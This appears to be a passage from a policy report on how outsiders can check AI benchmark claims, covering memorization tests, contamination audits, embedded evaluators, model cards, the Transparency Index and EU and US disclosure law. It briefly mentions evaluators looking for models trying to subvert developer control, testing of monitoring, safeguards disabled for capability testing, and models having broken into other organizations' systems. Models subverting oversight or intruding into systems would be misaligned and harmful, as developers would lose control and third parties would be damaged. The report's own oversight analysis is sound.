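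Liang and colleagues conclude that the models had memorized particular tasks and had also become unusually familiar with the twelve projects in SWE-bench. Their chart supports the first conclusion much better than the second. If the models knew those projects especially well, they should do better on new bug reports from them than on reports from other popular projects, but on average they did equally well on both. Their accuracy was much lower on newer reports from the twelve projects than on old SWE-bench tasks, which memorization would explain. But the newer reports may also concern code the models had never seen, which would also lower accuracy.

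They also removed whole functions from a file and had eight of the models rewrite them from the bug report, the function names and the rest of the file. They then measured the share of five-token runs in each model's answer that also appeared in the official code. For Claude 4 Opus, the share was 34.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 18.2% on the newer reports.

In a third test, the models saw only the lines of code before each change and had to continue them. They reproduced at least one changed passage exactly for between 11.7% and 31.6% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because some changes are a single obvious line that a model could guess. The researchers ran this test only on SWE-bench Verified, so there is no comparison set to show how often guessing would succeed.

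None of these results can be converted into a number of points on the benchmark, because a model that can name the right file from memory still has to write the fix, and in an ordinary test it could have found the file by searching the code. The models tested are also old by now. But the method needs only one question per task, and anyone could use it on SWE-bench Pro with any commercially available model. *How good is Mythos?*, a blog analysis of published results, suggests a similar test in which a model has to explain the solution from the problem description alone.

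#### What AgentSeal found in public code

*AgentSeal* describes an audit tool that searches public code for the answers to benchmark tasks, without running a model. The audit looked for copies of all 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, whose designers had relied on copyleft licences to keep those tasks out of training data.

| Finding | Amount |
|---|---|
| Official fix visible in the project's main code | About 75% of tasks |
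| Text of the official fix found in other public projects | 234 tasks (32%) |
| Hidden test code visible in the public record of the change | 148 tasks (20%) |
| Content matching the tool's own index of code collections | 12 tasks |

The 75% is expected, since the tasks come from changes that public projects accepted. The 234 copies elsewhere matter more, because a developer that avoided copyleft projects could still have collected the same code from a course exercise or another company's repository. However, the audit had no dates for these copies. Some may be newer than the models, and others may exist only because people copied the benchmark.

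The audit also marks 76 source projects as probable members of The Stack v2, a large public collection of code. It used a Bloom filter, a compact index that can report a false match but never misses a real one. But Scale counts only 41 projects in the entire benchmark, including the private tasks. The audit may have counted something else, so this finding needs an explanation before anyone relies on it.

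AgentSeal states that none of this shows that a model memorized a task. Memorization requires that the copy existed before the developer collected its data, that the developer collected it, that the filters missed it, and that the model retained it. AgentSeal tests the beginning of this chain, and Liang and colleagues' questions test the end. Someone could combine them by checking whether a model names the right file more often for the 234 copied tasks than for equally difficult tasks without copies.

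### Government institutes and restricted models

None of these methods works on a model that outsiders can't use. For Claude Mythos Preview, the best independent evidence came from organizations that Anthropic had given access, including the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). UK AISI tested Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. *How good is Mythos?* reports that Mythos Preview finished all the steps in three of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in two. The two models also completed nearly the same number of steps on average.

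This is the matched comparison of the two models that neither company had published in April, at least for one kind of task. It weakens the case, based on ExploitBench, that Mythos Preview was clearly better at hacking, though ExploitBench tests a narrower skill. Ten attempts are too few to distinguish a 20% success rate from a 30% one.

Government testers can also get versions of a model that customers can't. In one set of tests on OpenAI models, UK AISI had the company's cyber classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) switched off so that it could measure the models' underlying ability. People without this access can't repeat the result, and customers shouldn't expect the same behavior from the product.

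People without access can only compare a developer's figures with one another, but this can be useful. Mythos Preview scored 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems, 82 of which OpenAI's engineers had found to be seriously faulty. Even if the model solved all 418 others, it must have passed about 52 of the faulty ones. *How good is Mythos?* cites this as a reason to doubt Anthropic's claim that memorization was not a primary explanation for the improvement. The doubt is reasonable, though some of the 82 problems may have been solvable with a good guess.

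A Reddit user, cited in the same analysis, noticed a discrepancy in the Mythos Preview card. Anthropic's results table gives 77.8% on SWE-bench Pro, but measurements of the memorization filter chart imply 84.8%. The seven-point difference is twice the largest reduction that the filter made in the model's lead. The chart may use a different scoring rule or set of runs, but only Anthropic can explain the discrepancy.

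### Embedded evaluators

Companies have hired outside testers for years, but under narrow terms. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that testers often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Testing at that point can't show what happened during training and leaves little time to investigate odd results.

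In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place independent evaluators inside the company with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. The companies have since moved at different speeds and on different terms.

Anthropic first chose Accenture as an embedded evaluator, and Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic pays for the work and that the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that an embedded evaluator shouldn't have other significant business with the company it assesses. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the choice of METR on 15 October. By then, Anthropic had begun giving a METR team employee-like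 access. This choice is easier to defend because METR is a nonprofit, had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, and will publish its results. Anthropic also named SecureBio as an evaluator.

OpenAI followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organizations:

- Apollo Research will look for attempts by models to subvert their developers' control. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six people will work inside OpenAI for four months.
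- METR will examine misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and separately test its monitoring.
- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment tests, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire will analyze the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Outside assessors can get real access to OpenAI's work, but less than an employee has. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's list of what assessors may receive, which includes unfinished versions of models, source code, and training and evaluation data. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods, and that OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can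 suggest names.

Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complaining that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the program and the four choices but concludes, correctly on the published terms, that the program falls short of Altman's promise.

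These assessments focus on safety, which matters more to readers of benchmark tables than the missing Slack access. All four of OpenAI's assessors are studying alignment, safeguards or monitoring, and METR's work at Anthropic concerns risk. None of the announced plans includes re-running a published benchmark or searching the training data for test problems. The companies had good reason to start with safety after their models had broken into other organizations' systems. But the presence of independent experts inside OpenAI doesn't mean that any of them has checked the scores in its launch posts.

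### What a report on privileged access should state

Readers can't repeat an embedded evaluator's work, so they need to know the conditions under which it was done. Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose a checklist for this purpose, based on 25 earlier papers and interviews with ten experts. It has six parts:

- who the auditors are, with their expertise and background
- what they evaluated, including the model version and anything they left out
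- how they tested it and how readers should interpret the scores
- what access, time, money and computing power they had
- how the developer chose and paid them, what conflicts of interest they have, and what their contract forbids
- who reviewed the report, what changed as a result, and how readers can submit corrections

Under the checklist, auditors should also justify their choices and state their assumptions, the limits of their work, and what would make the results out of date.

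They then scored 20 reports from 2023 to early 2025, giving 0 if a report omitted a part, 1 for minimal information and 2 for a full account. The average score was 1.25 for what the auditors evaluated, 0.35 for access and resources, and 0.15 for independence and contracts. Only three reports scored above zero on independence, and all three came from developers. The seven by METR, Apollo and the government institutes scored zero. The scores measure only disclosure, so a zero means that readers had no way to judge whether an evaluator was biased.

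Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people who said that on 5 October, weeks after promising independence, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators publish. Anthropic says this doesn't describe all of its discussions. It says evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI says it seeks only the removal of confidential information, not approval of the full text.

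Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, are an example of such a compromise. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

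The right to describe these restrictions is the most useful term in the agreement because it lets readers know where evidence is missing, even though they still can't fully check a redacted report's conclusion. An audit card for the pilot could list the number of redactions and refused confirmations, so that readers would treat a report with one redaction differently from one with forty.

Staufer and colleagues concede that completing a card takes time that evaluators are already short of, and that readers may be unable to verify its contents. The first problem seems manageable, because most entries need only a sentence and evaluators can reuse many of them across reports.

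### Who can check which claim

The table sorts the claims in system cards and launch posts by who could check them at the end of 2026. "Publication" means the developer could make a claim checkable by releasing information. "Access" means an outsider has to use the model, the tasks or the data to check it.

| Claim | Who can check it now | What would close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 scores 58.6% on SWE-bench Pro's public tasks | Anyone who can pay, but without OpenAI's exact set-up | Publication of the harness, limits and results for each task |
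| One model on sale beats another under equal conditions | Any third party with the money for a matched re-run | No further help needed |
| Memorization doesn't explain a model's lead | The developer; outsiders can look for signs in models on sale | Publication of flagged tasks and saved patches, but only for detectable cases |
| Mythos Preview scores 77.8% on SWE-bench Pro | Anthropic and the organizations it admits | Access to the model |
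| GPT-5.5 scores 73.1% on Expert-SWE, OpenAI's internal benchmark | OpenAI | Access to the tasks |
| A score includes GraphWalks problems longer than the public limit of one million tokens | The developer | Access to a version that accepts longer texts |
| A retired model earned its old score | The developer, if it kept the model | Access, or publication of transcripts before retirement |
| A benchmark was absent from the training data | The developer, and any assessor allowed to search the data | Access to the data |
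| A model has a certain ability with its safeguards off | The developer and admitted testers such as UK AISI | Access to that version |

Developers can partly close some of the gaps left by outsiders' lack of access by publishing a model's answers. If Anthropic released Mythos Preview's patches for all 731 tasks, anyone could run the public tests on them and check the reported 77.8%. GraphWalks answers would be even easier to mark, because the network is written out in the question and a short program can compute the correct answer. But readers would still have to trust that the model produced the answers under the stated conditions, and that the developer hadn't picked the best of several runs.

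A small amount of access would remove most of that doubt. If an embedded evaluator re-ran 100 randomly chosen SWE-bench Pro tasks on Mythos Preview, the result would have a standard error of about four points. That would probably be enough to detect a reported score that was ten points too high, but not one that was three points too high. The re-run would cost a fraction as much as a full run, and the evaluator could publish the result without revealing how the model works.

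An outside tester could read a sample of tasks from an internal benchmark such as Expert-SWE, run the model on them and report how many were faulty, without making the tasks public.

Once a developer withdraws a model version, outsiders can no longer re-run benchmarks on it, though its scores may stay in comparison tables for years. Liang and colleagues, for example, tested dated versions such as GPT-4o from May 2024, and anyone who wants to repeat their work needs those exact versions. If someone later found a fault in the benchmark, saved transcripts would at least let outsiders mark the old answers again.

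Training data is the hardest thing for outsiders to verify. The system card for GPT-5.5 Instant, a faster relative of GPT-5.5, says that OpenAI used "diverse datasets", including publicly available information from the internet. That description is too general to show whether the data included SWE-bench Pro. A company is unlikely to publish its training data, for commercial and legal reasons, but an assessor with access could search the data for the 731 official fixes and report the number of matches.

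Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's specific safety claims. The same method would suit Anthropic's claim about memorization. OpenAI already lists training and evaluation data among the materials its assessors may receive, so the main thing missing is an agreement that assessors will examine the data.

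## Company practice and legal duties since 2019

For most of their history, model cards and system cards were voluntary. The format came from *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), a paper by a group of researchers, most of them at Google, presented at a conference in January 2019. It proposed that anyone who releases a machine-learning model attach a record of one or two pages. Developers had been releasing models whose faults were discovered only in use. For example, Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student, had found that commercial face-recognition systems couldn't detect her face, and she and others later showed that such systems made more errors on darker-skinned women.

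A card would list the developer, the model version, the intended uses, the metrics and the test data. Mitchell and colleagues also wanted results for separate groups of people and for combinations of groups. A face detector's overall score of 95% would not show, for example, that it found 99% of men's faces and 91% of women's.

Mitchell and colleagues hoped that buyers would use the cards to compare models, but their list of sections has no entry for a harness or for test problems in the training data. Their two examples were a smile detector and a toxic-comment detector. Each takes one input and returns one judgment, so there was no harness to describe. The proposal didn't require a company to reveal proprietary training techniques, and it allowed a minimal account of the training data if a full one wasn't possible. According to *A framework for fostering transparency in shared artificial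 intelligence models* (2021), Mitchell and colleagues also conceded that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it.

### GPT-4 and the limits of secrecy

Developers adopted the format but gave very different amounts of detail. *AI System Disclosures* (2024), by NTIA, a US government agency that advises on telecommunications, compares several examples. Meta's card for its first LLaMA model broke the training data down by source, including 4.5% from the code-hosting site GitHub. Its card for Llama 2 mentioned only a new mix of publicly available data. In March 2023, OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, hardware, computing power, training method and dataset construction. NTIA complains that readers of such documents can't tell whether a developer is deliberately obscuring information or doesn't have it.

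OpenAI's GPT-4 report was more open about contamination than many later documents. For each exam question, OpenAI searched the training data for three random strings of 50 characters from the question, ignoring spaces and symbols, and marked the question as contaminated if any of them matched. The report's tables show the share of contaminated questions in each exam and the scores with and without those questions. OpenAI used the lower of the two scores. It also left out BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks, because parts of it had accidentally ended up in the training data.

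The search was crude. If the training data contained only a tenth of a question's possible strings, three random picks would find a match with probability

1 − 0.9³ = 27%

If it contained half of them, the probability would be 87.5%. A paraphrased question would probably go undetected, and a match doesn't show that the training data included the answer. But OpenAI published these results in the same document in which it refused to describe its dataset, so a company can evidently keep its training data private and still report how much of a test that data contains.

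### Promises and the disputes of 2025

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, voluntarily promised the White House that they would publish a report on each significant new model, covering its safety evaluations, limitations and effects on matters such as fairness. This applied only to models more powerful than those already on the market. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. Neither set of commitments specified which benchmark settings a company should disclose.

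Companies were slow to show that they had kept some of these promises. By the end of 2024, 16 companies had signed the commitments to the White House, and 11 of them had published nothing about how they protected their models from theft, according to an earlier count cited in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025).

In 2025 there were several public disputes about documents that were late or missing:

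- Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March without a model card, calling the release experimental. It published a short card about three weeks later.
- OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April and said that it would not publish a system card, because GPT-4.1 wasn't a frontier model.
- xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its model card in August.

Critics of missing system cards mainly wanted the safety evaluations. A missing card mattered less for benchmark scores, which were usually in the launch post. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, but in the launch post it reported a score of 54.6% on SWE-bench Verified. In a footnote, it disclosed that it had left out 23 of the 500 problems because it couldn't run them on its own systems, and that the score would be 52.1% if those problems counted as failures. Readers can check this, since 54.6% of 477 problems is about 260, which is 52%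 of 500. The footnote is more useful than the asterisk OpenAI put beside GPT-5.5's SWE-bench Pro score a year later, even though GPT-5.5 had a system card.

In April 2025, Meta advertised its Llama 4 Maverick model's high rank on LMArena's public leaderboard, where people vote between two anonymous answers. The ranked version was an experimental one that Meta had tuned for conversation, not the one people could download. Meta's announcement called it experimental, but LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the model to suit human preferences. The downloadable version ranked far lower when LMArena tested it.

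A one-page model card in the 2019 format could have prevented the confusion, because "model version" is among its first entries. A technical report might also have helped, but Wan and colleagues found that Meta never published one for Llama 4.

### Whether longer cards are easier to check

System cards have become much longer. Workroom Productions' *How do LLM Makers Assess their Models?* (2026), a post by a software tester, counts six pages of assessment for Claude 3.5 in June 2024 and more than 200 for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the growth, because the Claude 3.5 document was a supplement to a longer card for Claude 3.

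Most of the new pages have little to do with benchmark tables. Only about 6% of the Mythos Preview card covers ordinary capabilities. Those capability pages contain much that outsiders can use, such as the test limits on Terminal-Bench and the memorization curves. The SWE-bench section of Anthropic's later card for Claude Opus 5 has no such curves.

Length is also a poor guide to safety reporting. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that developers of frontier models rarely report results on responsible-AI benchmarks, which cover subjects such as fairness and privacy. The original model card was meant mainly to report test results for different groups of people.

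A long card can make a score harder to check if the one relevant setting is in a footnote on page 190. A separate results file for each benchmark would help readers verify scores more than a longer card would.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The best-known attempt to measure disclosure across companies is the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Foundation models are large models that people can adapt to many uses. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) describes the project's aims as both measuring openness and encouraging it. The Index scores each company on 100 indicators and gives one point for each indicator that the company's disclosures satisfy. In the 2025 edition, 34 indicators concern the data, computing power and other resources behind a model, 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern its use.

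Two members of the team score every indicator separately. In 2025 they agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion. Companies could then respond, and by the end of that process scores had risen by an average of 9.7 points.

| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score | Who gathered the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | The Index team |
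| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | The companies |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40.69 | 95 (IBM) | Seven companies; the Index team for the other six |

Average scores rose sharply and then collapsed, but the editions differ too much to show that transparency did the same. In 2024 companies could earn points by putting previously unpublished facts in their reports. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) covers the 14 developers that supplied such a report, out of 19 contacted. In 2025 the team also scored companies that had declined to write one. It replaced 55 of the indicators, changed another 36 and kept nine unchanged. The team made several indicators stricter so that companies would have to disclose something useful, according to the project's page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Under the old rules, for example, a company could earn a point for describing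 its model as capable of "text generation".

New entrants account for much of the fall. Readers can use the 2025 paper to work out scores in both editions for eight companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and Writer. Their average fell 5.8 points, from 52.9 to 47.1, compared with the overall drop of 17. AI21 Labs, the only other company in both editions, fell slightly. The stricter indicators account for part of the 5.8-point drop.

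Some companies did disclose less, though. OpenAI named its provider of computing power in 2024 but not in 2025, and AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data. Among the six companies that appear in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI had the two highest scores in 2023 and the two lowest in 2025.

#### Four points for benchmark reporting

The Index is a weak measure of how companies report benchmark scores, because only four of its 100 indicators concern capabilities:

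- Twelve of the 13 companies published capability results when they released their models.
- Seven listed the capabilities that they had specifically trained for.
- Two, AI21 Labs and IBM, published the code and prompts needed to reproduce the results.
- None disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each earned only the first of these four points. If OpenAI had published a complete record for every score, with code, prompts and a contamination analysis, its total would have risen from 35 to 37. A company could gain three points by describing its water use, organization chart and whistleblowing policy, which are reasonable things to want from an AI company but don't help anyone compare two coding scores.

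The four indicators also miss some of the most important details. None covers whether a company tested its rivals' models under the same conditions, and none specifically covers reasoning effort or time limits, though published code might reveal them. Scoring is all or nothing, so a vague warning about contamination and a nearly complete analysis can both score zero. Anthropic's later memorization filter might not have earned the point for overlap, because it compared the models' answers with official solutions instead of measuring what was in the training data.

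A zero can also mean that nobody found the information. For the six companies without their own reports, the Index team had human researchers and an AI agent search public documents. On average, the agent found relevant information that the researchers had missed for 13 indicators per company, and the researchers found information that the agent had missed for eight. The first edition relied on human researchers alone.

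Still, quirks of scoring are unlikely to explain the contrast among the four indicators. Nearly every company publishes results, very few publish the means to reproduce them, and none satisfied the indicator on overlap. Wan and colleagues suggest this is because good results help sell a model. Publishing the code and the overlap can only lower a buyer's confidence in the score, unless competitors do it too.

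### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act was the first major law to require makers of general-purpose AI models to document them. New models had to comply from 2 August 2025, and the European Commission could begin enforcing the rules a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

Developers have to make very little of the documentation public. They must publish a summary of their training data, but they can mention public code in it without revealing whether that code includes the 731 fixes in SWE-bench Pro. Most of the other documentation goes to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, or to businesses that build products with them.

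A voluntary Code of Practice sets out how companies can comply with the Act. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, regulators will presume that companies that adhere to the code are complying. By late 2025, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had signed it, xAI had signed part of it, and Meta had not.

The strictest duties cover only models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones. Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a signatory sends the AI Office a "Model Report" on such a model by the time it goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later in some cases. For each evaluation relevant to systemic risk, the report includes:

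- the results, the tasks and the scoring method
- how the developer ran the test and tried to bring out the model's full ability
- comparisons with human scores where they apply, between versions of the model and between test settings
- at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs, and more if the AI Office asks

This is considerably more than any launch post contains. Even five samples can reveal a common fault. If a third of a benchmark's tasks are faulty, as OpenAI's engineers found with SWE-bench Pro, five random samples have about an 87% chance of including at least one faulty task. If a fault affects one task in twenty, the chance is only 23%.

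#### When a coding score becomes a risk score

An ordinary benchmark result falls under this duty only if it helps to explain a systemic risk. The boundary is not always clear, because Anthropic and OpenAI have both cited ordinary benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, when assessing whether a model was dangerously autonomous. If a company relies on such a result in its Model Report, the AI Office should receive the score and a description of the test. A score for reading charts from scientific papers would usually fall outside the duty.

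The Act itself may go further. For models with systemic risk, its Annex XI calls for a detailed description of evaluation strategies and results, not limited to tests of dangerous abilities. The *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* leaves this part of the annex to the chapter on safety and security. The AI Office could therefore argue that it may ask for ordinary benchmark results too, although a developer could reply that the Act requires evaluations in order to identify and reduce systemic risks.

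A developer doesn't have to run a competitor's model to meet the Model Report's requirements. The required comparisons are between versions of the developer's own model, so OpenAI, for example, would not have to test Claude.

Contamination isn't listed among the contents of the Model Report either, but two other provisions could apply to it. Annex XI covers how developers clean and filter their training data, which could include removing test problems. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* also requires signatories to update a Model Report when new developments undermine its evaluations so much that its case for acceptable risk no longer holds. Evidence that a model had memorized an important safety test could meet that condition. The updated report needs a version number, a date and a changelog, much like the changelog in Anthropic's card for Opus 4.6.

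The Code also bars signatories from training on the inputs or outputs of independent evaluators' tests without permission, which helps protect future tests. Signatories may not block evaluators from publishing a finding for more than 30 business days, except in unusual cases. These terms are firmer than those some companies were seeking from embedded evaluators in October 2026.

The public sees much less of this information than the AI Office does. Signatories publish summaries of their Model Reports only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove sensitive commercial information.

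### State laws and the White House accord

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model, summarizing their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They must also publish a framework for managing these risks. The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a serious danger that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

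Developers report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services and regularly send it summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. They can redact trade secrets from their public documents but have to describe what kind of information they removed and why. The same rule would improve company cards, because when a setting is missing, readers currently can't tell whether the company withheld it or forgot to include it.

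The table compares how the EU and California treat the kinds of information that a reader of benchmark scores might want.

| Information | EU: AI Office | EU: public | California: public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe-risk assessment | Full report | Summary, where necessary | Summary |
| Settings of a severe-risk test | Yes | Not necessarily | Not specified |
| Ordinary coding or knowledge score | If relevant to systemic risk; otherwise arguable | No duty | No duty |
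| Matched re-run of a rival's model | No duty | No duty | No duty |
| Contamination analysis of an ordinary benchmark | No specific duty | No duty | No duty |

SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company that exaggerated its model's mathematics score wouldn't break that rule, though it might break general laws against deceptive advertising. Those laws don't specify which test settings a company must report alongside an accurate score.

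New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, addresses severe risks, as California's law does. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 introduces audits from 2028. An auditor could find things a company leaves out of its own report, but an audit of how a company manages severe risks wouldn't require anyone to check a coding score.

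The White House accord of September 2026 also provides for outside auditors and internal controls. It is voluntary, so a company can break its commitments without breaking the law.

### The case for mandatory detail

Lawmakers have concentrated on severe risks for a good reason, since a misleading score on a coding test is a much smaller problem than a biological weapon. But benchmark scores influence large purchases, and the market hasn't produced the information that buyers need to judge them. Wan and colleagues don't expect market forces to improve transparency on many of the subjects where companies are most secretive, and they suggest considering regulation. (One of the leaders of the Index, Rishi Bommasani, also helped to write the EU's Code of Practice.)

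Requiring every company to publish its contamination findings would also remove the disadvantage of being the first to do so. A company that publishes them alone looks worse than a rival that never checked.

NTIA gives another argument for a standard format. It reports that most people who commented on the subject wanted disclosures that readers could compare, and it cites EDGAR, the public database where American companies file financial reports, as an example of how government could help. A similar database for benchmark results wouldn't need to cover how a company builds its models. It could leave developers free not to publish a score, and require them to file settings only for the scores they advertise.

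#### Security and trade secrets

Companies have given the Index several reasons for keeping information private. Google says that attackers could poison its training data if they knew the sources, and that competitors could work out its methods from figures on computing power and model design. Anthropic gives one general reason for 27 of the 100 indicators, which is that it is protecting its competitive advantage and intellectual property.

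These are fair reasons not to publish a dataset or a list of memorized problems, but they don't justify withholding most test settings. A company could give the list to a regulator in confidence and publish the share of benchmark problems that appear on it. OpenAI published such shares for GPT-4 without revealing its data sources.

Companies have also been more willing to discuss security than their general statements suggest. Eight of the 13 companies in the 2025 Index, including Google and Anthropic, described how they protect their models from theft. Wan and colleagues think disclosure at that level reduces security little, if at all.

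#### Cost

Seven companies wrote reports for the 2025 Index. Each had four weeks, with up to two more on request. One company declined because its team was too busy. A duty to record test settings would require much less work than a 100-item questionnaire, but re-running every competitor's model under matched settings would require much more, particularly for a small developer. The EU's Code lets smaller companies give less detail in their Model Reports, and a law on benchmark scores could do the same.

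Making matched re-runs compulsory would be a mistake, because each company would pay for its own version of the same comparison. It makes more sense to require developers to disclose enough detail for one independent tester to do all the re-runs.

#### Box-ticking

The worry about box-ticking is better founded. IBM scored 95 in the 2025 Index, and nearly all of its disclosures follow the format of the sample answers that the team had sent out. This shows how closely a company will follow a form once it decides to do well on it, but it isn't evidence of bad faith, since IBM disclosed far more than its competitors. The Index also scored five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and all five finished in the middle of the ranking. Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid a low score but have little reason to earn a high one.

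A form set by law can also become outdated. If legislators had made the 2019 model card compulsory, developers of coding agents would now have to report results by skin type but would not have to name the harness. The Index team could replace more than half of its indicators between editions, which a legislature can't easily do. A law could instead require developers to give enough information for a competent outsider to repeat an advertised score, and let a standards body keep the list of fields up to date.

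The effect of a disclosure rule also depends on which fields it requires. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 systems that carry out scientific research with AI. Developers had released code for 83% of them, but the random seeds or run records needed to reproduce a result for only 38%. A rule that required only code would show high compliance but leave most results as hard to check as before.

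A law that only required developers to publish the contamination analyses they had already done would give them a reason not to do any. The law would have to require developers to run a minimum check, such as a search of the training data for strings from each test, and report the share found. The search would miss many contaminated problems, as OpenAI's search for GPT-4 could have. But outsiders can't run such a search without special access, and the report would give them a figure that no company in the 2025 Index had adequately disclosed.
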